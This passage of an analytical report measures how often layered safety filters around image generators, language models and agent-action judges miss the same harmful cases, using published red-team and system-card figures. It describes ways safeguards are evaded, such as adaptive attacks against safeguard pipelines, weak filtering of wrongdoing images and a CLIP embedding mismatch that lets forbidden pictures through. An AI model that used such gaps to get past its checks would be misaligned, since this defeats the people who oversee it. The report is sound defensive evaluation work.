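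Commercial filters can also perform poorly. OpenAI's moderation service missed 96.0% of violative images in *JailbreakDiffBench*, but in the multi-message attack it was the best of the four output classifiers that were not vision-language models. The two studies used different images and categories of harm, so a filter's score in one is a poor guide to its performance in the other.

### The data needed to measure joint failure

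To measure joint failure in a stack with a prompt filter, an edited image model and an output classifier, a study would need to turn off all blocking and publish one row for each case:

| Column | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Case | An identifier, the category of harm and the random seed |
| Origin | Whether the prompt was fixed in advance or adapted, to which layers, and after how many attempts |
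| Prompt filter | Its verdict on the prompt |
| Original model | Whether its picture is violative, according to the grader |
| Edited model | Whether its picture from the same prompt and seed is violative |
| Output classifier | Its verdicts on both pictures |
| Complete stack | Whether a user would have received a picture, and whether that picture is violative |

The test has to run each prompt through the original model as well as the erased one to show what would have happened without erasure. If the original model produces a harmless picture, the erasure has prevented nothing. The output classifier has to judge both pictures, because separate scores for the two layers would not show whether partial erasure has made the harm harder for the classifier to recognise.

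Anyone could use these rows to calculate φ for each pair of layers, within each category and overall. They could also calculate the joint miss rate for all three layers, which the pairwise values alone do not determine. The same record for harmless prompts would show how many false refusals each layer adds. If a second grader judged a sample of the pictures, including some the first grader considered harmless, readers could estimate how much grading errors affect the results.

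None of this requires publishing the prompts or pictures. A table of case numbers and verdicts would give an attacker little help, and even the counts for each combination of verdicts would be enough to calculate φ. Fixed and adapted prompts should be counted separately, since φ depends on the mix of cases.

Chouldechova and colleagues write that the problems they describe with summary scores are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the original researchers kept very detailed logs. The existing records were insufficient for their own case study, so they had to run new experiments.

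## Measured correlation in safety layers around language models

Image researchers have seldom recorded two layers' results on the same cases. The main exception is the TwoHamsters test, which covers only one pair of filters, NSFW-T and Q16. Two studies from 2026 directly measured correlation for many pairs of safety layers around language models. Many prompt filters in image products are language models, and the statistical problems are the same for text and images, so the two studies give some idea of how strong the correlations might be, what causes them, and how easily a tester can misread them.

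### Seven safeguards around one model

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) put seven safeguards around a language model and found positive correlations in all 15 pairs they could measure (φ between 0.30 and 0.75). They argued that the layers failed together because they all protected the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the experiment with better controls in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and the results no longer supported that explanation.

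In the repeat experiment, the researchers ran an automated attack with 100 harmful goals against Vicuna-7B, an open model that refuses relatively few requests. The attack adapted to each safeguard separately, and the researchers ran everything three times.

| Safeguard | How it works | Harmful aims achieved | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
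| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same halfway through the network | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses | 65% | 20% |
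| Guard model | Uses a separate language model to classify text | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference, and the 3% success rate against it applies only to this attack. A second attack achieved 19% of the aims against the guard model with about a thirtieth of the attempts. A correlation measured under one attack may also apply only to that attack.

### The no-safeguard baseline

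For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar average φ, 0.62, when they compared the three runs against the unprotected model with each other. Those runs involved no safeguards. They were correlated because some aims were easier to achieve than others, and the attack tended to succeed on the same ones each time. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not, on their own, strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

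Correlation between two safeguards can be attributed to them only if it exceeds this baseline. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded it, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair therefore clearly failed together more often than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. The safeguards were still far from independent, and a φ of 0.6 greatly reduces the benefit of a second layer, whatever causes the correlation.

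Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the correlation came from difficulty. When they controlled for how often each aim had succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty therefore accounted for 71% of the association, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. But the share was only 34% on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. The remaining correlation could come from weaknesses that the safeguards share, from the grader, or from the wording of the benchmark's prompts.

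The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values do not show that the layers complement each other. The guard model missed 3% of the aims and the likelihood filter missed 72%, and with miss rates that far apart, φ cannot exceed about 0.11. The pair reached that maximum, so the filter probably stopped almost none of the aims that got past the guard.

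A baseline also needs more than two runs. On Llama-2, comparing the first two runs gave a φ of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. Adding a third run lowered the average to 0.30, with individual comparisons as low as 0.17, and that result no longer held.

The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which came from successful attacks. Counting these refusals as safe responses would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. Image researchers who use a commercial model as a grader could make this mistake, because a moderated model may decline to describe the harmful images that successful attacks produce.

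### Filters that change nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each safeguard the same 800 prompts to find out whether they miss the same ones. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both counted as failing whenever the model gave a harmful answer. Any two filters that block nothing would have the same correlation, so it isn't evidence that these two depend on each other.

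A filter can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the results with the probe correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

This error is especially likely with image generators, because many harmful prompts lead to harmless images. For example, most of the adversarial prompts in OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 led to safe images. A prompt filter that blocked only those prompts would have a high block rate but prevent no images that violate policy.

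### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked complete stacks and compared the results with estimates from the single-layer tests. In each estimate, they counted an aim as achievable only if the attack had achieved it against every layer separately.

| Stack | Estimated from single layers | Measured on the stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers without the guard model, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
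| Six layers without the guard model, Llama-2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| All seven layers, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The six-layer stacks let through more than the estimates predicted. On Vicuna, the estimated improvement over the best single layer was 17 percentage points, but the actual improvement was 7. The differences among the seven-layer results are too small to distinguish from chance.

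Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the errors to interactions between layers. Luck in the attack probably matters as well. If a run happens to fail against one layer, the estimate treats the whole stack as safe for that aim. The no-safeguard baseline shows how large this effect can be. Each run against the unprotected model achieved about 74% of the aims, and with φ at 0.62, the share that two runs would both achieve is

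0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 66.7%.

A tester who mistook these two runs for tests of two layers would calculate 7 percentage points of protection even though there were no layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards directly, the estimates were too low by a similar amount, 6.7 to 8.7 points. One of these pairs combined the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly filter. Both blocked almost nothing under this attack, so they had little opportunity to interact.

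Single-layer results can also overestimate an attack's success against a stack of layers. In the first version of the study, they predicted that an attack would achieve 19% of the aims against six layers, but a direct attack achieved none. The second version changed both the attack and the filters' thresholds. A stack may therefore stop an attack only because the attack is weak.

False refusals were also worse than estimated. When each layer was tested alone, 60% of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer, but the full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single layer had refused. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused all but two. The likely cause here is interaction between the layers, because the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator change what the model receives, which alters the internal activity that the probes read.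 An image product that rewrites prompts could have similar interactions.

The guard model alone refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers more than tripled the false refusals without measurably improving safety under this attack.

### A rule layer and four judges

The second study tests layers that check the actions of AI agents, such as a command to delete a database or publish a password. Yang collected verdicts from a rule layer and four judges on 1,119 proposed actions. The rule layer compares the text of an action with 174 patterns. The judges are general-purpose language models that decide whether to allow the action, give a warning, block it or refer it to a person. Nobody adapted the actions to the defences. The miss rates cover the 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

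Two of the judges, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, missed 10.5% each. If they had failed independently, they would have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. The rule layer missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but it and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The published rates imply these counts:

| Pair | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Both stop it | φ |
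|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and judge | 29 | 30 | 30 | 471 | 0.43 |
| Rule layer and judge | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 | −0.02 |

A second judge caught 30 of the 59 actions that the first judge had missed. The rule layer caught 52 of the 59, despite being less accurate overall.

The other pairs were similar. When Yang counted a referral to a person as a miss, the six pairs of judges had φ values from 0.33 to 0.60 and were worth 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers. The four pairs of a rule layer and a judge had φ values from −0.03 to 0.05 and were worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, as a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth only 1.26 layers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found comparable correlations on a labelling task unrelated to safety filters. The average φ between nine language-model judges was 0.39, and all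 nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Individual miss rates were much less stable than the correlations. In one set of tests, a version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 actions, and in another set, an older version missed 21. In both sets, pairs of judges were clearly correlated, but pairs of a rule layer and a judge were not.

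The rule layer may be less independent than these figures suggest. A formal test did not establish independence for any of the four pairs. Within each of the three collections the actions came from, all four pairs tended to fail together, though not by a statistically significant amount. Combining the collections hid this tendency because the rule layer did worst on a set of cloud-security actions on which most of the judges did better than usual. On 558 risky commands from another team's benchmark, every layer missed most cases, and pairs of a rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

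Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. Shared difficulty explained 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals. The judges also had the same instructions, which may have contributed to their shared mistakes.

### What an extra layer contributes

People usually justify adding a layer to a stack by citing its accuracy. To test that reasoning, Yang took each of the four possible sets of three judges and counted the actions that all three missed but an extra layer would stop. The totals below cover all four sets, so an action can count more than once. Referrals to a person count as misses.

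| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Additional actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud-security rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer stopped almost four times as many of the actions that the other judges had missed. The extra cloud-security rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but stopped no additional actions in any of the stacks, because the judges already caught everything the new rules did. An accuracy score counts these redundant catches in full, but the value of an extra layer depends only on how it performs on cases that get past the existing layers.

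The accuracy of each layer still matters. The list of 50 patterns contributed little, and the main rule layer missed 52.9% of the cloud-security actions, so even if it had failed independently of the judge, it would have missed more than half of the actions the judge missed there. Similarly, the word list in *JailbreakDiffBench* would stop only about one in six of the prompts that a language-model filter missed, even if the two failed independently.

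The way Yang counted referrals also changed some conclusions. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. When Yang counted referrals as catches, the rule layer's lead over a fourth judge shrank to 31 against 21. Testers of image products have to make a similar decision about monitoring that happens after the user receives the picture. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse involving biological risks, and sometimes suspends accounts. Such monitoring can prevent later harm, but it should not count as blocking the original image.

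### From text to images

Yang's judges all read the same text, whereas a prompt filter reads a request and an output classifier examines a picture. A request and its output can differ greatly in harmfulness, even when both are text. In 5,000 paired judgments from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people labelled 17.1% of prompts as harmful but only 2.9% of responses. An automated grader missed 76 of the 146 harmful responses, and educational or explanatory framing accounted for 63 of these misses. Similar framing could mislead a prompt filter for images, but much of it would not appear in the finished picture, so an output classifier that sees only the picture would have a good chance of catching the violation. Giving that classifier the user's prompt would help it detect harms such as privacy violations, but would also expose it to the same misleading words as the prompt filter.

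In OpenAI's stack for Images 2.5, a language-model check and the monitor's input check both examine the request, so their misses may be about as strongly correlated as those of two judges in Yang's study. The output check has evidence that the prompt checks lack, so its correlation with them may be closer to the near-zero figure for NSFW-T and Q16.

The same monitor also checks the output, but the two checks do not necessarily miss the same things. *SingGuard* (2026) tested safety models on pictures without any text, and some models that are strong on text did very badly. Llama Guard 3's vision model scored 0.0025 for detecting weapons, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means finding none. If a developer used such a model to check both prompts and pictures, the correlation between the two checks' misses would probably be low, but only because the picture check would miss nearly everything.

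Neither study shows how much a shared policy contributes to joint misses, because neither varied the layers' instructions while keeping the models the same. An image study could test this by giving one monitor two differently worded versions of a policy and comparing how often its prompt and image checks fail together.

Yang's results also provide little evidence about adaptive adversaries. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that an attack designed against a whole pipeline of language-model safeguards succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests, while a non-adaptive attack succeeded on none.

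Correlation will be hardest to measure in the products that let the fewest harmful prompts through. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven layers around Llama-2, none of 300 attempts succeeded, so there were no joint failures to analyse. An image product that lets through 1% of 1,000 test prompts would provide only about 10 joint failures.

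## What developers' own figures show

When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the product's thinking mode produced so few violative images from 3,112 adversarial prompts that the company ran the prompts again to collect more. The results are unusually direct evidence about a commercial stack, because OpenAI recorded the verdicts of two layers on the same violative images. It published the counts but not the correlation, so the two-by-two tables, φ values and other derived figures below are calculations from OpenAI's numbers.

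### Two layers on the same images

OpenAI wrote the prompts to produce images that would break its policy in every category it tracks. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus decided whether it broke the policy. For each image that did, OpenAI then checked whether the image layer would have blocked the image and whether the prompt layer would have blocked the request. The image layer is the monitor's check of the finished image. It is less clear whether the prompt layer is the classifiers that screen requests before they reach the image tool, the monitor's own check of the text, or both.

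The standard mode produced 685 violative images:

| Standard mode | Image layer misses | Image layer catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer misses | 27 | 129 | 156 |
| Prompt layer catches | 60 | 469 | 529 |
| Total | 87 | 598 | 685 |

The thinking mode produced 464:

| Thinking mode | Image layer misses | Image layer catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer misses | 58 | 184 | 242 |
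| Prompt layer catches | 49 | 173 | 222 |
| Total | 107 | 357 | 464 |

In both modes, the number of joint misses is close to what independence predicts:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Image layer's miss rate | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Prompt layer's miss rate | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Joint misses predicted by independence | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| Actual joint misses | 27 | 58 |
| φ | 0.08 | 0.02 |
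| Highest possible φ | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers (minimum possible) | 1.83 (1.16) | 1.96 (1.39) |

In the standard mode, the prompt layer caught 77.2% of all violative images and 69.0% of those the image layer missed. In the thinking mode, it caught 47.8% and 45.8%. The prompt layer was therefore almost as effective on the image layer's misses as on violative images overall.

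Given the sample sizes, the true φ could plausibly be from 0 to 0.15 in the standard mode and from −0.07 to 0.11 in the thinking mode, though the second range should be wider because of the repeated prompts. Even 0.15 would be well below the 0.33 to 0.60 that Yang found between pairs of language-model judges reading the same text. The result is closer to the near-zero correlation between NSFW-T and Q16 in the TwoHamsters test, as expected for layers that start from different information. If the monitor's text check is part of the prompt layer, the same model ran both layers' checks, and they still failed almost independently.

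Pooling the two modes would give a φ of 0.09, higher than in either mode alone. The two layers would jointly miss 85 images, compared with the 67 expected if they failed independently. Both layers do worse on images from the thinking mode, so pooling the modes raises the correlation between their misses.

### Harder images in thinking mode

The thinking mode's safety training reduced violative images from 22.0% of attempts to 6.7%, but the share of violative images that both filters missed rose from 3.9% to 12.5%. So undetected violative images made up almost the same share of attempts in both modes, at 0.87% in the standard mode (27 of 3,112) and 0.84% in the thinking mode (58 of 6,944). If the filters had still missed only 3.9% of violative images, about 18 would have escaped detection in the thinking mode instead of 58.

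OpenAI reports that 99.1% and 99.2% of all attempts were safe. It correctly explains that the thinking mode improves safety by producing fewer bad images in the first place, but on these prompts the training improved the final result very little.

The most likely explanation is that the training mainly removes blatant cases that the filters would have caught anyway, leaving cases that are harder for both filters. A rough calculation treats the training as a third layer. It misses 30% of the cases that would have produced a violative image in the standard mode, and the pair of filters misses 3.9%. If the training and the pair of filters failed independently, 1.2% of cases would get past all three layers, but the actual figure is 3.8%. The φ between the training and the pair of filters is 0.29, just below the maximum of 0.31 for these miss rates. This calculation assumes that every violative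 image in the thinking mode has a counterpart in the standard mode on which the filters would have reached the same verdict. That can't be exactly true, because the two modes produce different images. Still, a stack can evidently have two filters that are nearly independent of each other and a third layer that adds almost nothing to them.

Some of this could be chance. Based on the counts alone, the true rate of undetected images in the thinking mode could be anywhere from about 40% lower to about 50% higher than in the standard mode. Even a 40% reduction, though worthwhile, would be much smaller than the 70% reduction in violative images.

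The filters may also have received different inputs in the two modes. The thinking mode can turn a short prompt into a much more detailed image plan. If the prompt layer checked the user's words in one mode and a rewritten version in the other, the rewriting might explain part of the drop in that layer's catch rate from 77.2% to 47.8%. It would not directly explain why the image layer's catch rate also fell, from 87.3% to 76.9%.

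The repeated runs also complicate the figures. They produced 6,944 images from 3,112 prompts, an average of 2.2 per prompt, so some prompts must count more than others. Several of the 58 undetected images could come from a single prompt. OpenAI must also have data on how often a prompt that failed once succeeded on a later run, but the system card does not include it. That data would be more useful than the overall average for estimating how often a persistent user would succeed.

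The thinking mode's results affect how to interpret other tests of filters. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports tests of the filters on a video generator. OpenAI made the test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual training to avoid harmful requests. Depending on the category, the checks on finished videos caught between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of the violative ones. Using such a model is a sensible way to get enough violative material. But if the released model avoids the most blatant requests, the violative videos that reach its filters will be harder to catch, and the real catch rates may be lower.

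### Errors by the grader

All the Images 2.0 figures depend on the grader's decisions about which pictures violated policy. Judging each picture ten times reduces random errors, but not a mistake the grader makes every time. OpenAI does not identify the model behind the grader or say how closely that model is related to the monitor.

If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless pictures as violative, that would add about 12 pictures to the standard mode's violative total and 32 to the thinking mode's, because the thinking mode produced many more harmless pictures. If both layers correctly allowed these pictures, the table would count them as joint misses. Without them, φ would be −0.01 in the standard mode and −0.13 in the thinking mode. Undetected violative pictures would make up 0.48% of attempts in the standard mode and 0.37% in the thinking mode, so the training would look somewhat more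 useful.

The opposite error would hide correlation. If the grader and the monitor overlook the same kind of violation, pictures that pass both layers never enter the table. Adding 20 such pictures to the standard mode, less than 1% of those the grader considered safe, would raise φ to 0.19. Raising it to 0.4 would take about 90. A few grading errors can therefore change φ noticeably, but the grader would have to be fairly inaccurate for the true correlation to be as strong as the one between Yang's judges.

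OpenAI's test did not include an adaptive adversary. Its rates also do not apply to ordinary use, where hardly anyone uses prompts designed to break the rules, so the 0.87% rate cannot be applied to the 4 billion images that people create each week.

### Differences between policy areas

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 combine all kinds of harm. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI published results by policy area but no longer separated the layers. It reports whether each adversarial prompt led to a safe image, a block or a violative image that would have reached the user. Images 2.5 has two models, Sunburst and Flare, and these are the results for Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the others, gives violative images as a share of blocks and violative images combined.

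| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Violative image shown | Shown, as a share of cases without a safe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
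| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Across all prompts, violations appear to get through about five times as often for wrongdoing as for sexual content. Among cases where the model did not produce a safe image, the difference is nearly fortyfold. The model itself avoids most violations involving wrongdoing, but the filters stop relatively few of the rest. For sexual content, nearly all the protection comes from the filters.

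These percentages rest on few cases. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each area. The smallest numbers that fit the percentages are 193 sexual prompts, 1 of which led to a violative image being shown, and 245 wrongdoing prompts, 7 of which did. On those counts, the true share for wrongdoing could be between about 9% and 40%, while the share for sexual content is unlikely to exceed about 3%. The perfect score for extremism appears to come from 39 prompts, 6 of which did not end in a safe image.

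Flare and Images 2.0 show the same contrast. For Flare, the share was 1.2% for sexual content and 26% for wrongdoing. For Images 2.0, it was 2.3% and 20%. All three models received the same prompts, so this is weaker confirmation than three separate tests would be.

The last column is also not a true miss rate, because OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked if moderation stopped it and no image appeared. The blocked prompts may include some that would have led to a harmless picture. A prompt filter that blocks sexual requests very readily would therefore make the sexual category look better than it is.

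The contrast probably arises because nudity is usually obvious in the picture and often in the prompt, whereas an illustrated set of instructions may be harmful only if its contents are accurate. If so, both layers have less evidence to work from in wrongdoing cases, and their weaknesses coincide. If two equally good layers missed independently within each area, each would have to miss 7.6% of the sexual cases and 47% of the wrongdoing cases to produce the shares for Sunburst. In the test's mix of these cases, independence across the two areas combined would predict a joint miss rate of 1.9%, but the actual rate would be 3.9% and φ would be 0.17. The overall φ of 0.08 for Images 2.0 suggests that the layers' weaknesses do not coincide this closely in every area. Without separate scores for each layer, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether wrongdoing gets through because of a weak prompt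 layer, a weak image layer, or both.

When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in April, 0.87% of attempts in the standard mode ended in an undetected violative image. In September, when it used Images 2.0 as the baseline for its successor, the figure was 1.64%. The product had not necessarily become worse. The prompts, grading and filter settings could all have changed, and OpenAI does not say which mode it used as the baseline. Since two tests of one product can differ this much, it is unwise to rank companies by figures from their own separate tests.

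The difference between Sunburst's 1.09% and that 1.64% is not statistically significant, and neither is any other difference in violative images shown. Both new models did produce significantly more safe images than Images 2.0. Flare's results are more relevant to correlation. It reduced the cases without a safe image from 24.7% to 20.6%, but the share of those cases that reached the user barely changed (6.6% for Images 2.0 and 6.8% for Flare). So when a model makes fewer violative images, the remaining ones are not always much harder for its filters to catch, at least when the improvement is this small.

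### The price of another layer

Neither the Images 2.0 nor the Images 2.5 results include false refusals. This is a serious omission when assessing independence, because a layer can be independent of the others and still be useless. For example, a prompt filter that refused 77% of all requests at random would catch as large a share of the violative images as OpenAI's prompt layer did in the standard mode, and its φ with the image layer would be close to 0, but it would also refuse 77% of harmless requests.

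OpenAI's older results for GPT-4o's image generator, from March 2025, do include both kinds of error. They are reported for the red team's conversations as a whole, for automatically generated conversations, and for particular kinds of content. The table gives the scores as error rates, with prompt and output blocking alone (before) and with the chat model's refusals added (after).

| Test conversations | Unsafe output, before → after | False refusals, before → after |
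|---|---|---|
| External red team, all | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| External red team, erotic | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| External red team, violent, abusive or hateful | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Automated, all | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Automated, illicit instructions | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |
| Prompts resembling real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

The chat model's contribution varies widely. It stopped 44% of the violent, abusive or hateful output that the other layers let through in the red team's conversations, 19% of all unsafe output in the automated ones, and 4% on prompts resembling real use. False refusals also increased most where the safety gain was largest, more than doubling to about one in five.

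These figures are not enough to tell whether the chat model fails independently of the filters. OpenAI would also have to publish the share of all unsafe requests that the chat model stops on its own. If that share is 36%, then stopping 36% of the filters' misses on the red team's conversations is consistent with independence, but if it is 90%, the failures are strongly correlated. The Images 2.0 results are more informative because they include each layer's standalone catch rate and the overlap.

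The red team tried various ways to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test that it could run on later versions of the stack. The inputs were therefore adapted to an earlier version, and OpenAI could change the stack after the inputs were fixed. An adversary who could try again on the final version would probably do better than these fixed inputs.

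The scores also appear not to be simple pass rates. For illicit instructions, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on 25 conversations from the red team, but with 25 pass-or-fail cases, the highest score below 1 would be 0.96. The automatic grader may have given partial credit, in which case a score of 0.971 does not necessarily mean that 2.9% of the conversations produced unsafe output. The error rates in the table are therefore approximate.

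### Missing figures

Among these OpenAI releases, only the one for Images 2.0 has the counts needed to calculate φ:

| Release | What OpenAI reports | Overlap between layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Stack with and without chat refusals, including false refusals | No |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Output checks by policy area, including false refusals | No |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Prompt layer, image layer and both together | Yes, for all areas combined |
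| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Final outcomes by policy area | No |

The Images 2.5 results are better than their predecessor's in some respects, since they include policy areas and significance tests. But readers can no longer check whether the two layers still fail almost independently. OpenAI could make this check possible again by also reporting, for each policy area, how many violative images the prompt layer misses, how many the image layer misses, and how many both miss. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations and safeguards.

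For some harms, OpenAI has described a test without giving the result. It built a set of 772 images to test how well the monitor in Images 2.0 recognises pictures that could help someone make dangerous biological substances, but reports only that the monitor performed comparably to OpenAI's safeguards for text. For Images 2.5, it repeats this statement without giving the size of the test set.

Disclosure about child sexual abuse material has improved recently. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects such material, covering offline and online evaluation, performance across demographic groups, and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, call this a rare step in a field where platforms have depended on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers".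 Depending on so few classifiers is a reason to expect correlated failures. GPT-4o's image generator, for example, used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on both uploaded and generated pictures, so a weakness in that classifier could affect both checks. A separate classifier also looked for generated sexual content involving minors. Even a thorough evaluation of a single classifier cannot measure how often other layers catch what that classifier misses.

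OpenAI's φ values do not necessarily apply to other companies' products. Google's prompt and image filters cover partly different categories, and Black Forest Labs combines its own filters with those of other suppliers. Either arrangement could make failures more or less correlated than they are in OpenAI's stack. The values also may not apply to all versions of OpenAI's product. The company limits its Images 2.5 findings to the safeguard settings it tested, and customers can choose a lower moderation setting for some of its image models.

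Outsiders can recover a little of the missing information from error messages. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a message that includes the stage at which moderation blocked a request ("output") and the category ("sexual"). If blocks at the prompt stage are labeled similarly, a tester could count blocks by stage, but those counts would not be enough to calculate φ. For example, if an outside tester had run the standard-mode prompts behind the 685 violative images, the product would have blocked 529 at the prompt stage and 129 at the output stage, and delivered 27 images. The tester would not have known that the image layer would have missed 60 of the 529.

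## Outside tests and incidents in deployed products

An outsider who asks a commercial image generator for something forbidden gets a picture, a refusal or an error message, and can seldom tell which layer acted. A refusal might come from the chat model or a prompt filter, and an error might be a technical fault or a blocked picture. If the picture is harmless, the product may have rewritten the prompt, training may have steered the image model toward something milder, or the model may have failed to draw what the user wanted.

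A violative image is more informative because it shows that every active layer missed the same input. But a single image would add only one joint miss to a two-by-two table like those for Images 2.0 and leave the other three cells blank, so it isn't enough to calculate φ.

An alarming picture may also reach a user without any filter having malfunctioned. There are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What would prevent it |
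|---|---|---|
| Failed layers | The policy forbids the picture, but every check that covers it let it through | Better checks, or checks that miss different things |
| Absent layer | The policy forbids the picture, but no check covers it | An additional check |
| Permissive policy | The company allows the picture | A stricter policy |

An image from a deployed product is evidence of correlated misses only if the product's safety layers failed. The image alone doesn't show whether they did, so an outsider has to rely on other clues, such as the company's terms of service, its response to a complaint, or the pattern of the product's refusals.

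### The filters in DALL·E 2 and 3

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, reconstructed part of OpenAI's older safety stacks from outside. They relied mainly on timing, since a refusal that arrives before the product could have finished a picture cannot come from a check of that picture. Most of DALL·E 3's refusals came early, but a small group came at about the time a finished picture normally would, which suggests an output classifier. In ChatGPT, the late refusals came with a message about a problem generating images, so users could easily have thought the product had malfunctioned when a filter had blocked the picture.

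According to a reconstruction by Villa and colleagues, a request to DALL·E 3 had to pass four filters. The language model that rewrote the prompt could refuse it, a text filter checked the rewritten version, a third filter checked the prompt's embedding, and a fourth checked the picture. DALL·E 2 had no language model, and its text filter included a word list. The evidence is better for the order of the filters than for how each one worked. Villa and colleagues relied partly on earlier research and OpenAI's system cards for the mechanisms, and they describe the comparison of embeddings only as a possibility.

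To find out whether the two products used the same filters, they sent 84 adversarial prompts to both:

| | DALL·E 2 accepts | DALL·E 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepts | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 rejects | 11 | 18 |

The products disagreed on 19 prompts. DALL·E 3 sometimes gave different verdicts on the same prompt, so chance may explain a few of these disagreements. But DALL·E 2 rejected 23 of 100 rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had made pictures from, so the filters were probably different.

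The two products still tended to accept the same prompts. They had 47 acceptances in common, compared with the 38 that independence predicts, and the counts give a φ of 0.49. The correlation is between two whole products, not two layers of one stack, and it measures acceptances, many of which may have led to harmless pictures. Some prompts sound more harmful than others, and this alone would produce a positive φ, as it did between Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks on an unprotected model.

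Villa and colleagues also compared DALL·E 3 with OpenAI's public moderation service. DALL·E 3 accepted 19 of the 363 prompts that the service flagged and rejected 1,308 of the 3,039 that the service did not. Villa and colleagues concluded that the service was not one of DALL·E 3's filters, although OpenAI could have been using the same classifier with a looser threshold. Either way, a laboratory stack built around the public service is a poor stand-in for DALL·E 3.

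Villa and colleagues' most relevant finding for joint failure is a mismatch between the language model and CLIP, the embedding that steers the image model. CLIP encodes some sentences with different meanings almost identically, while the language model can tell them apart. For one such pair, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.956 in a public CLIP model. The language model may therefore approve a prompt as harmless while the image model draws something the rules forbid, leaving only the output classifier to block the picture.

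### White Circle's test of OpenAI and Google models

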